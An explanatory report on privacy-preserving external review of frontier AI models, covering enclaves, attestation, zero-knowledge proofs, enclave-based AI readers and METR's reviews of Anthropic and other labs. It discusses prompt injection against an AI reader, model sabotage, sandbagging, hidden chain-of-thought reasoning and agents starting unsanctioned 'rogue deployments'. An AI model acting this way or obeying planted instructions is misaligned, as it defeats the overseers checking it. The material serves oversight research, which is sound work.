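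A strict output cap also restricts legitimate review. Suppose a model represents each word fragment with 7,000 numbers, called activations, at every layer, and each number takes two bytes. One fragment then produces 14 kilobytes of activations per layer, so a megabyte holds about 70 fragments from a single layer. A reviewer who wants to study the activations from thousands of answers has to analyze them where the model runs and export only the conclusions.

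### How an enclave shows what it is running

If the analysis runs next to the model, whoever owns the computer could gain access to the other side's secrets. A reviewer could copy the weights, and a developer could read the reviewer's test questions and train the model to pass them, much as KPMG prepared for inspections it knew about in advance. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets poorly.

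A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that is supposed to keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. The chip encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. The enclave can also prove which software it is running, a process called attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this works:

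1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next before handing over control to it, much as the Pentagon's cybersecurity assessors hash a firm's evidence.
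3. The developer and the reviewer each send the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and that number, which shows that the report is new. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. Each side checks the signature. It then compares the hashes with the ones it gets by building the same software from public source code, or by asking someone it trusts to do so.
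5. If everything matches, each side encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them in.

Attestation only identifies the software. If the agreed program secretly emails the test questions to the developer, the hashes will still match, so both sides have to read the code first. This is awkward when the code for running the model is itself a trade secret. Trask and colleagues address this by letting the developer black out the sensitive parts, while the software checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, which includes basic mathematical operations but nothing that can send data out.

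They also speculate that if a model tampered with the software around it during a test, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. That seems too optimistic, because by their account the enclave hashes each layer as it loads, so a later change wouldn't necessarily show up. They warn that an administrator who could log in might alter the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash.

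Attestation only makes it hard to run the wrong software unnoticed. A stricter solution would be a chip that can run only one model, with the weights fused into the metal. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this as too inflexible for an industry that releases new models so often.

### Internal signals without the weights

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, combines an enclave with output limits so that reviewers can study a model's internals without getting its weights. The enclave holds the model, a standard interface lets the reviewer request particular measurements, and an export system limits how much of the results can leave.

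Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a model's activations look deceptive when it answers 1,000 questions, with each answer 500 word fragments long. Using the same figures as before, the raw activations from one layer would be about 7 gigabytes, which would take 19 years to export at a megabyte a day. Under the new design, the reviewer could send a small detector into the enclave and get back one two-byte score per question, or 2 kilobytes in all. The reviewer could use the scores to judge whether the activations look deceptive, while learning very little about the weights.

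Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a similar system. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write that reviewers using the system could record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, and see which parts of the model handle a given input. Reviewers could also calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output.

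The ICML paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but says that engineers still need to build and test the measuring interface. It also analyses the remaining risks. One is that measurements may look harmless individually, but many of them together can reveal something about the model's design. The developer therefore needs a limit on the total information revealed, and someone has to estimate how much each type of measurement reveals.

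### Pilots so far

Three trials show how far the technology has got.

| Trial | Model | Hardware | What the reviewer could do | Measured slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2, a small public model | H100 GPU | Ask questions | None reported |
| Google DeepMind with AVERI and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | One H100 GPU | Ask questions | None reported |
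| Pour Demain, on Tinfoil's service, 2026 | GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters | Eight H200 GPUs | Study internal signals | 33% |

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, organised the 2024 trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 as a stand-in for its own models, and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the two organisations spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

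*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the trial as a success because a government body and an AI company shared control of an evaluation. But neither side had a real secret at stake, as OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The reviewer could also see the model's whole design, which a developer of a frontier model would want to hide.

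On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a trial with Google DeepMind, the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing organisation, tested a Gemini model with unpublished prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from MLCommons, a group that produces AI benchmarks, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI decrypted the answers and its own staff graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google couldn't see the prompts or answers, and neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

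The trial was limited to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, which ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold its weights. Linking many GPUs creates new ways for information to leak, since the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model. The trial also protected AVERI's secrets as the evaluator, but gave it no more insight into the model than a customer would get.

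Both write-ups put the slowdown from GPU enclaves below 5 per cent, but neither trial measured it. The 2026 paper takes the figure from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, looked for public measurements and found almost none for machines with several GPUs.

The most informative figures come from Pour Demain's prototype, which used Tinfoil's service. On Tinfoil's blog, McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33–38 per cent on GLM-5.1, citing a Pour Demain technical brief. But their table gives 33.4 per cent for GLM-5.1, and the 38.3 per cent comes from another run whose model they don't name. The overhead for GLM-5.1, whose parameters are published, is therefore about a third.

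They trace most of this overhead to how the inspection tool makes the model run. Normally a computer's main processor records the long series of instructions needed to produce one word fragment, and the GPU replays it on a single command. The inspection tool has to copy out activations as each layer runs, so it turns the recording off, and the processor issues the instructions one at a time. An enclave encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU, which makes each instruction slower. When the second model ran with the recording off but without the tool, the enclave overhead was 33.1 per cent, nearly as much as with the tool.

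The percentages compare slow running inside an enclave with slow running outside one, so they leave out the delay caused by the slow mode itself. In the second model's timings, normal running outside an enclave took 0.445 seconds. The inspection tool alone raised that to 1.567 seconds, and using the tool inside an enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds, nearly five times the normal time. The tool therefore caused most of the increase. Engineers could probably reduce the delay by using the slow mode only for the layers a reviewer wants to see.

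Even a fivefold slowdown shouldn't prevent a review. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes the same inspection tool, reports an evaluation on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 that took under four and a half minutes outside an enclave. A 38 per cent overhead would bring that to about six minutes, if it stayed the same across several machines.

A bigger drawback is that the tool currently works only with the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. In the auditing experiments, reading activations usually helped less than fine-tuning a model or searching its training data. An enclave could in principle support either method, and Tinfoil says that it and a partner have measured the overhead of further training for a large model, Kimi K2-Thinking. A pilot that let reviewers fine-tune a developer's secret model would be more valuable than another that only let them ask it questions.

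*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and the ones in use. Trask and colleagues attribute this gap more to the time people spend on legal agreements and code review than to the cost of computing. More trials may follow, since NIST, the US government's standards institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use OpenMined's software. But the evidence comes from only a few closely connected teams. For example, Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who led Pour Demain's research, moved to OpenMined in September 2026, according to OpenMined.

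### Who should worry about a broken enclave

An enclave protects its users as long as the owner of the computer and the maker of the chip don't collude against them. In the Gemini trial, Google owned the model and ran the cloud that hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Rewriting the model to use only public code would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of its code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

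AVERI's prompts were probably safe, since Google would have risked a scandal by stealing a few test questions. But AVERI still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. The 2024 trial divided trust better because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither the developer nor the evaluator owned the machine. A stronger test would use real secrets, as the 2026 trial did, on a neutral host like the one used in 2024.

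Enclaves can also fail without collusion. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of widely used enclaves, and in some cases recover the keys that the chips use to sign their reports. Manufacturers generally say they didn't design enclaves to resist attackers with physical access.

These attacks are a risk to whichever party doesn't control the building where the server is kept. If the server is in the developer's data centre, a dishonest developer could read the reviewer's test questions, or forge an attestation report and substitute a better-behaved model. The developer risks little, because its weights never leave its premises. If the server belongs to the reviewer or a cloud company, someone there could copy the developer's weights. A shared room with seals and cameras would help both sides, but it would bring back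 many traditional inspection procedures.

Ordinary software mistakes are another danger. WhatsApp uses enclaves so that an AI model can summarise messages without Meta reading them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems from a security audit of the system, including eight severe enough that attackers might have used them to bypass the privacy protections. Meta has far more security engineers than most AI evaluators, so a small organisation that built its own system would probably make similar mistakes.

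Outsiders also can't easily check GPU protection, the part of the system that matters most for AI. Rameshan and Messmer (2026) found NVIDIA's hard to inspect because it is proprietary and very complex. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that enclaves have vulnerabilities and lack security certifications, but considers them a significant extra layer of defence. It seems right to use them as an extra layer in a review too. A developer that wouldn't trust a reviewer with its weights under a contract alone might do so if an enclave and an export limit were added.

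Finally, like the Pentagon's hashes, attestation doesn't show that customers are getting the same weights the reviewer tested. A developer could address this by serving customers from enclaves too, and letting them compare the hash with the reviewer's. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for such a service, which could protect both users' data and the model. Serving every customer this way would be a much larger commitment than setting up one enclave for a review.

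### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers a way to check a model without trusting a chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For an AI model, it could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes what they are without revealing them. The developer can't later switch to other weights without the proof failing.
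2. The reviewer sends a question. The developer runs the model and returns the answer, along with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
3. The reviewer checks the proof, which takes much less work than running the model.

Checking a calculation can be easier than doing it. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a reviewer can quickly test whether a multiplication is right. Suppose the developer says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Computing A × B the usual way takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers. The reviewer can instead choose a random list of 10,000 numbers, r, and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. This takes only about 300 million multiplications, and if C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

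In this simple version, the reviewer sees all the matrices. A zero-knowledge proof uses related checks on committed values and adds random masking, so the reviewer learns only whether the calculation was right. Producing the proof takes the developer far more work than running the model normally, because the developer must commit to the calculation in a form that supports these checks.

In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang described a system called zkLLM, which they tested on language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It could prove one run of the largest model in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to a 1,000-question test would take more than ten days. A trillion-parameter model is about 77 times larger, so if the time grew in proportion, the same test would take over two years on the same hardware. Better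 methods and more machines would shorten this. It would also be shorter for the many large models that use only some of their weights for each word fragment.

Proving something about training is harder because training involves running the model a vast number of times. In 2024, Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented ZkAudit, which lets a developer commit to its training data and weights and prove that it trained the model on that data. The developer can then prove other facts, such as whether the data included a particular copyrighted work. They demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than frontier models. ZkAudit hides the weights and data but not the model's architecture, which developers usually also want to keep secret.

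Zero-knowledge proofs protect the developer's secrets but not the reviewer's. The developer has to see each test question to run the model on it, so it could save the questions and train on them later. An enclave is better for a reviewer who wants to reuse a test.

The proofs may be more useful for checking that the product in use is the one reviewers inspected, which Huawei's reviewers could not do. A developer could commit to every answer it gives customers, and a regulator could later demand proofs for a random sample. If the developer secretly used a different model for 1 per cent of answers, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. At zkLLM's speed, 300 proofs would take about three days for a 13-billion-parameter model. The regulator would still need a way to make sure the developer had recorded every answer.

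### An AI reader inside the enclave

Cryptographic proofs and attested programs work only for precisely defined questions, but many of reviewers' questions require judgement, such as whether the developer ignored warning signs in its test results or trained the model in a way that would teach it to hide its reasoning. A person can answer these questions by reading the developer's internal documents, but will then remember what was in them.

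In 2025 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using a capable AI model as a trusted third party that reads both sides' secrets in a closed environment and releases only what they have agreed to share. In a review, the developer and the reviewer would first agree on the question, the files, the AI model that would read them, its instructions and the permitted form of the answer. Both could use attestation to check that the enclave was running exactly the setup they had agreed on. The AI model would then read the files and answer, perhaps only yes or no, and the enclave would erase everything.

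Human reviewers remember what they read, and contracts and locked rooms can't change that. Using an AI reader inside the enclave could solve this problem, because it can study a complete training recipe and keep nothing afterward. It could also follow up on strange results, as a human reviewer would, without the developer having to approve each new question. A simple program can enforce the limit on the answer. If the program lets out only a single yes or no, the AI reader can't reveal more than that, even if it malfunctions or someone has tampered with it. Each additional answer still reveals more information, as in inspections of nuclear warheads, so the two sides would have to limit the number of answers too.

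*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a related system in which an AI model in an enclave assesses applications for research funding. The enclave signs each result before releasing it, so outsiders can verify how the system produced the result without seeing the model. In an audit of an AI developer, the signature would let a regulator confirm that nobody had edited the answer, but it would not show whether the answer was right.

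The main weakness of an enclave is that the developer chooses the input files, and the enclave will process them even if they are false or incomplete. Reviewers could reduce this risk by connecting the enclave directly to the systems that record training runs and periodically sending someone to check the connections. That person would see some of the developer's secrets, though probably far fewer than someone who read all the files.

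The developer might also plant instructions in the files to manipulate the AI reader, a technique called prompt injection. Both sides will want to examine the reader beforehand, so an open-weight model is the natural choice. But the developer can then test injections on an identical copy until one works. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but the developer would then have to trust a reader it couldn't inspect. A panel of models from different makers, deciding by majority vote, would be harder to fool or corrupt.

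Honest mistakes would be common too. A reader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless files would raise about 100 false alarms in a set of 10,000. The developer would need a way to appeal, for example by giving the enclave more documents that explain a flagged file. The developer could abuse this by submitting slightly different explanations until one worked, so the enclave would have to record every failed appeal for the reviewer to see.

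Researchers have built working prototypes of AI readers in enclaves, but nobody appears to have used one on a frontier developer's real records. A one-word answer would also be hard to act on. A regulator told only "yes" would have to decide whether to delay a product worth billions without seeing the evidence, and the developer would surely demand reasons. A longer answer would be more persuasive, but each added sentence could reveal a trade secret.

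## Observed reviews of frontier developers in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, some developers have let outsiders read their secrets and publish their conclusions. Most of the public documents about these reviews come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do on their own. Every review was voluntary, and nearly everything known about them comes from the reviewers and developers. Both have reasons to describe the reviews favorably, since METR wants to keep its access and the developers want credit for granting it. METR's accounts are most useful where METR admits something awkward, which it does fairly often.

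### What Anthropic showed METR in 2025

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up. Sato, a METR employee, later listed what was cut from it in an online comment: wording from a questionnaire that OpenAI had answered, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. According to Sato, none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

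Anthropic shared more that August, when it gave a small METR team the draft of a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acts against its developers' wishes in ways that help bring about a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the draft was unredacted and came with an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from the company's tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. The two sides talked in a shared Slack channel and on calls.

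Anthropic also gave METR permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. Confidentiality terms can evidently prevent two reviewers of the same model from discussing it with each other unless the developer agrees.

METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions on which METR's assessment would rest. It resembles the management representations that company auditors collect. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included these:

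- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on the relevant dangerous abilities.
- METR knew about every unusual feature that would substantially raise those abilities.
- The model's chain of thought was unaltered, and Anthropic hadn't penalised the model for reasoning about deception there.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
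- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.

The answers remain confidential, but METR's account shows that at least one was wrong at first. Anthropic initially indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error mattered because a model that loses reward for revealing bad intentions may learn to hide them. If METR had filed the answers without asking for details, the error might have gone unnoticed.

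METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen their employer's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the checklist. One interview is barely a check, but the method takes few resources, and if METR interviewed twenty people, a company that wanted to lie would have to worry about what each of them might say.

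### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts it planned to make, and METR judged them by four tests.

| Test | What it asks | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic cut, and how much? | Fairly small passages, each marked in the text, on data filtering, training methods, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons true? | Yes: every cut protected against misuse or covered commercially sensitive material |
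| Balance | Does the developer's interest outweigh the public's? | Yes: publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or even some harm |
| Materiality | Does any cut matter to the reviewer's assessment? | Only estimates of the computing power behind Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it |

The materiality test is the most valuable of these because it lets readers see what they have to take on trust. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold even the two material items, but asked it to describe them. The published report therefore discloses that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). METR couldn't directly verify that estimate, so readers are relying on METR's judgement of a number supplied by Anthropic.

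Florida's hurricane modellers can also redact trade secrets, but the commissioners who vote on the model can still read them. In this review, only Anthropic's staff and a reviewer with no authority over the product saw both the redacted and unredacted versions.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's document before publication, under their mutual non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR describes an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for leaks and wouldn't judge the conclusions. A reviewer with more critical conclusions would want that limit written into the contract.

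In March 2026, METR (2026) checked five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. The fifth was labelled "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. These disagreements are minor, but the labels are only meaningful if someone checks them. METR did not identify any redaction in either report that served only to spare Anthropic embarrassment.

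### Publishing disagreement

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report ended in broad agreement. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic revised the report to address many of them, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. This was good for the report, but it also meant the public saw a milder review than the one Anthropic first received.

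In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. In a review from May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but accepted it because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model.

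METR published two versions of this review. One covers the report as METR first received it, which is the version METR recommends, and the other anticipates Anthropic's corrections. This is better than publishing only the last draft because readers can see the errors the developer made before anyone pointed them out.

A reviewer under a duty of confidence can publicly call a developer's argument inadequate and still be invited back, as METR was that autumn. This is a fairly weak test of independence, though, because METR criticised the reasoning but endorsed the conclusion, so Anthropic didn't have to delay or withdraw anything. None of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described here found the models too dangerous to use.

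The May review also shows that the four tests, which apply to redactions, miss sensitive evidence that a developer never puts in its report. The February report contained no redactions. It summarised internal test suites, monitoring and survey results without including them, and according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR didn't assess whether leaving the material out was appropriate. Reviewers could close the gap by applying the materiality test to everything they saw, whether or not the developer had ever planned to include it in the report.

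### Four developers and a silent exit

In those reviews, METR assessed arguments that Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR chose the question itself and asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.

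METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public facts about it that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

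METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments very hard to stop.

METR also set out what the companies got in return:

- Any of them could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information.
- Each could redact or anonymise its own non-public facts. METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
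- METR set itself a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR says plainly that it did some of this to protect its working relationships, and it stands by its conclusions.

Letting companies leave without the public learning they had taken part seems the most damaging of these terms. A company whose private report went badly would have the most reason to leave. The public can't tell whether these results cover four companies out of four or four out of six. Even if no company left, METR had to negotiate redactions knowing that each could threaten to. Publishing the list of participants on the first day would be a simple fix, because companies could still leave but people would ask why they had.

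The report avoids comparing the four companies, so a customer or regulator can't use it to find out which one watches its agents least carefully. Avoiding comparisons probably made the companies more willing to share, since each could expect not to look worse than a rival.

### How METR keeps secrets

METR sees the secrets of several competing developers, so how it handles information internally matters as much as its contracts. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to strictly limited, and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels. Labels don't always prevent leaks, as when a New York Fed analyst sent labelled documents to Goldman Sachs. METR also uses technical barriers that stop staff from sharing a document outside the organisation unless they explicitly mark it for that.

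When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the company "playful-panda lab". Only the people working on an evaluation can generate or read the model's answers, and they use a private copy of METR's code. Similar limits would have given the FDA chemist confidential information about far fewer drugs to trade on, though they also leave fewer colleagues to spot a mistake. METR loosened the separation during the 2025 sabotage review so that more of its staff could discuss it.

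New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR warns them about slips that are easy to overlook, such as displaying a revealing meeting title on the screen outside a room, betting on a public prediction market, or denying that METR has access to something. For example, if a friend asks about three laboratories and the employee says "no" to the first two but "I can't discuss that" to the third, the friend can infer that METR has access at the third. METR also logs slips and near misses and reviews each one.

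These measures mainly prevent careless leaks. The developers' main worry is where METR's staff may work next, and METR's published description doesn't mention any limit on that.

The measures also helped METR obtain a SOC 2 Type I certification, in which an outside auditor checks that an organisation has suitable security controls in place on a particular date. A Type II report would test whether the controls kept working over several months. METR's auditor checked the design of its controls in the winter, so the audit could not have caught a mistake made in the spring. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident, but they failed. METR believes that neither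 incident revealed sensitive information, but it called both near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should show they can handle privileged access before they get it, and that developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights. The rules for chemical weapons inspectors use almost the same words about minimum information, but those inspectors know which chemicals they are looking for. METR learned about the pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought by asking follow-up questions about an answer that had seemed fine, so nobody could have listed that evidence as necessary in advance.

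The guidance describes what member companies do or are considering and doesn't set a standard. It says outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly if disclosing the methods would reveal company secrets. It gives no protocols for sharing findings while protecting such secrets, and says these still need to be developed.

### Reviewers inside the company

An embedded reviewer works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in this way. According to METR (2026), the full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of METR's staff received a redacted version. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, for which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each supplied one person for three weeks.

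In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can observe models during training, follow release decisions, and talk to employees directly. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic, which had also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation, announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic doesn't just publish the evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead read it and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic also says that evaluators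 shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

Press accounts of the terms of METR's review at Anthropic seem to conflict. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six METR evaluators publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both can be right, since a company that can't block a report may still be able to remove parts of it. The evaluators' freedom to publish would then depend on how much Anthropic removes.

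### The dispute over publication

Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Yet in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI had said they should have "editorial independence".

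According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the two companies held to this position until at least 5 October, and by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some reviewers appeared to have moved beyond it. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work, because evaluators it already knows decide on their own methods, findings and publications. New evaluators need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied to Reuters that it sought approval over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and it lets reviewers disclose that it made substantial cuts.

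OpenAI's reply is compatible with its public promise if "editorial independence" covers conclusions but not every detail. Anthropic's reply is harder to reconcile with Amodei's words. A right to approve a newcomer's report is editorial control, even if it is temporary and the newcomer may well misread an unfamiliar system. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, appears to be one of the newcomers, so it may have less freedom to publish than METR.

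Stan also mentions a contract that Reuters saw. The contract reportedly says that laboratories already using it let reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would go much further than either company's public position.

Reuters reported two measures under discussion to stop leaks, one of which would have the developer's employees observe embedded evaluators. An observer could stop an evaluator from photographing a screen but would make it harder to interview staff. An employee who thought the company had misled its reviewers would be unlikely to say so with a colleague in the room. In 2025, METR could contact Anthropic's employees privately.

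The other measure would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If it applied to individuals, it would address the concern found in studies of auditors, in which rival companies avoided sharing an audit partner but not an audit office. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could hardly have worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI as it did in 2026, and few other organisations could take its place. Either version would still let a person finish at one company and start at its rival days later, so a waiting period between the two jobs would be more useful.

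A third source told Reuters that laboratories may consider some of the information needed to judge a model's risk to be crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) had already reported doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The answer depends partly on what happens when the evidence for a finding is itself a trade secret, and such a case arose within two weeks.

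### When the best evidence is a trade secret

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models improve much faster than expected may not develop safeguards quickly enough. Its size is also among the most valuable things a rival could learn.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes terms under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence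 it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

In 2025 Anthropic made a few small redactions, only two of which METR considered important. METR got deeper access in 2026 but could publish less of what it learned. The different subjects of the two reviews probably explain this better than a change in Anthropic's willingness to disclose. Evidence of whether a model is sabotaging its developers comes largely from the model's behaviour, whereas evidence of how fast a company's research is moving comes from its plans, methods and results.

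The missing evidence would have mattered to readers, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain. Outside scientists, who can't see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

The review still gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, considered that figure more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97,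 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out, and Anthropic evidently did not redact the comparison, though it could have.

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is sharper than the one in May because it concerns a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

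Ajeya Cotra, who led the Frontier Risk Report, had argued for more openness in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" a company's safety claims, and that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. Publishing evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

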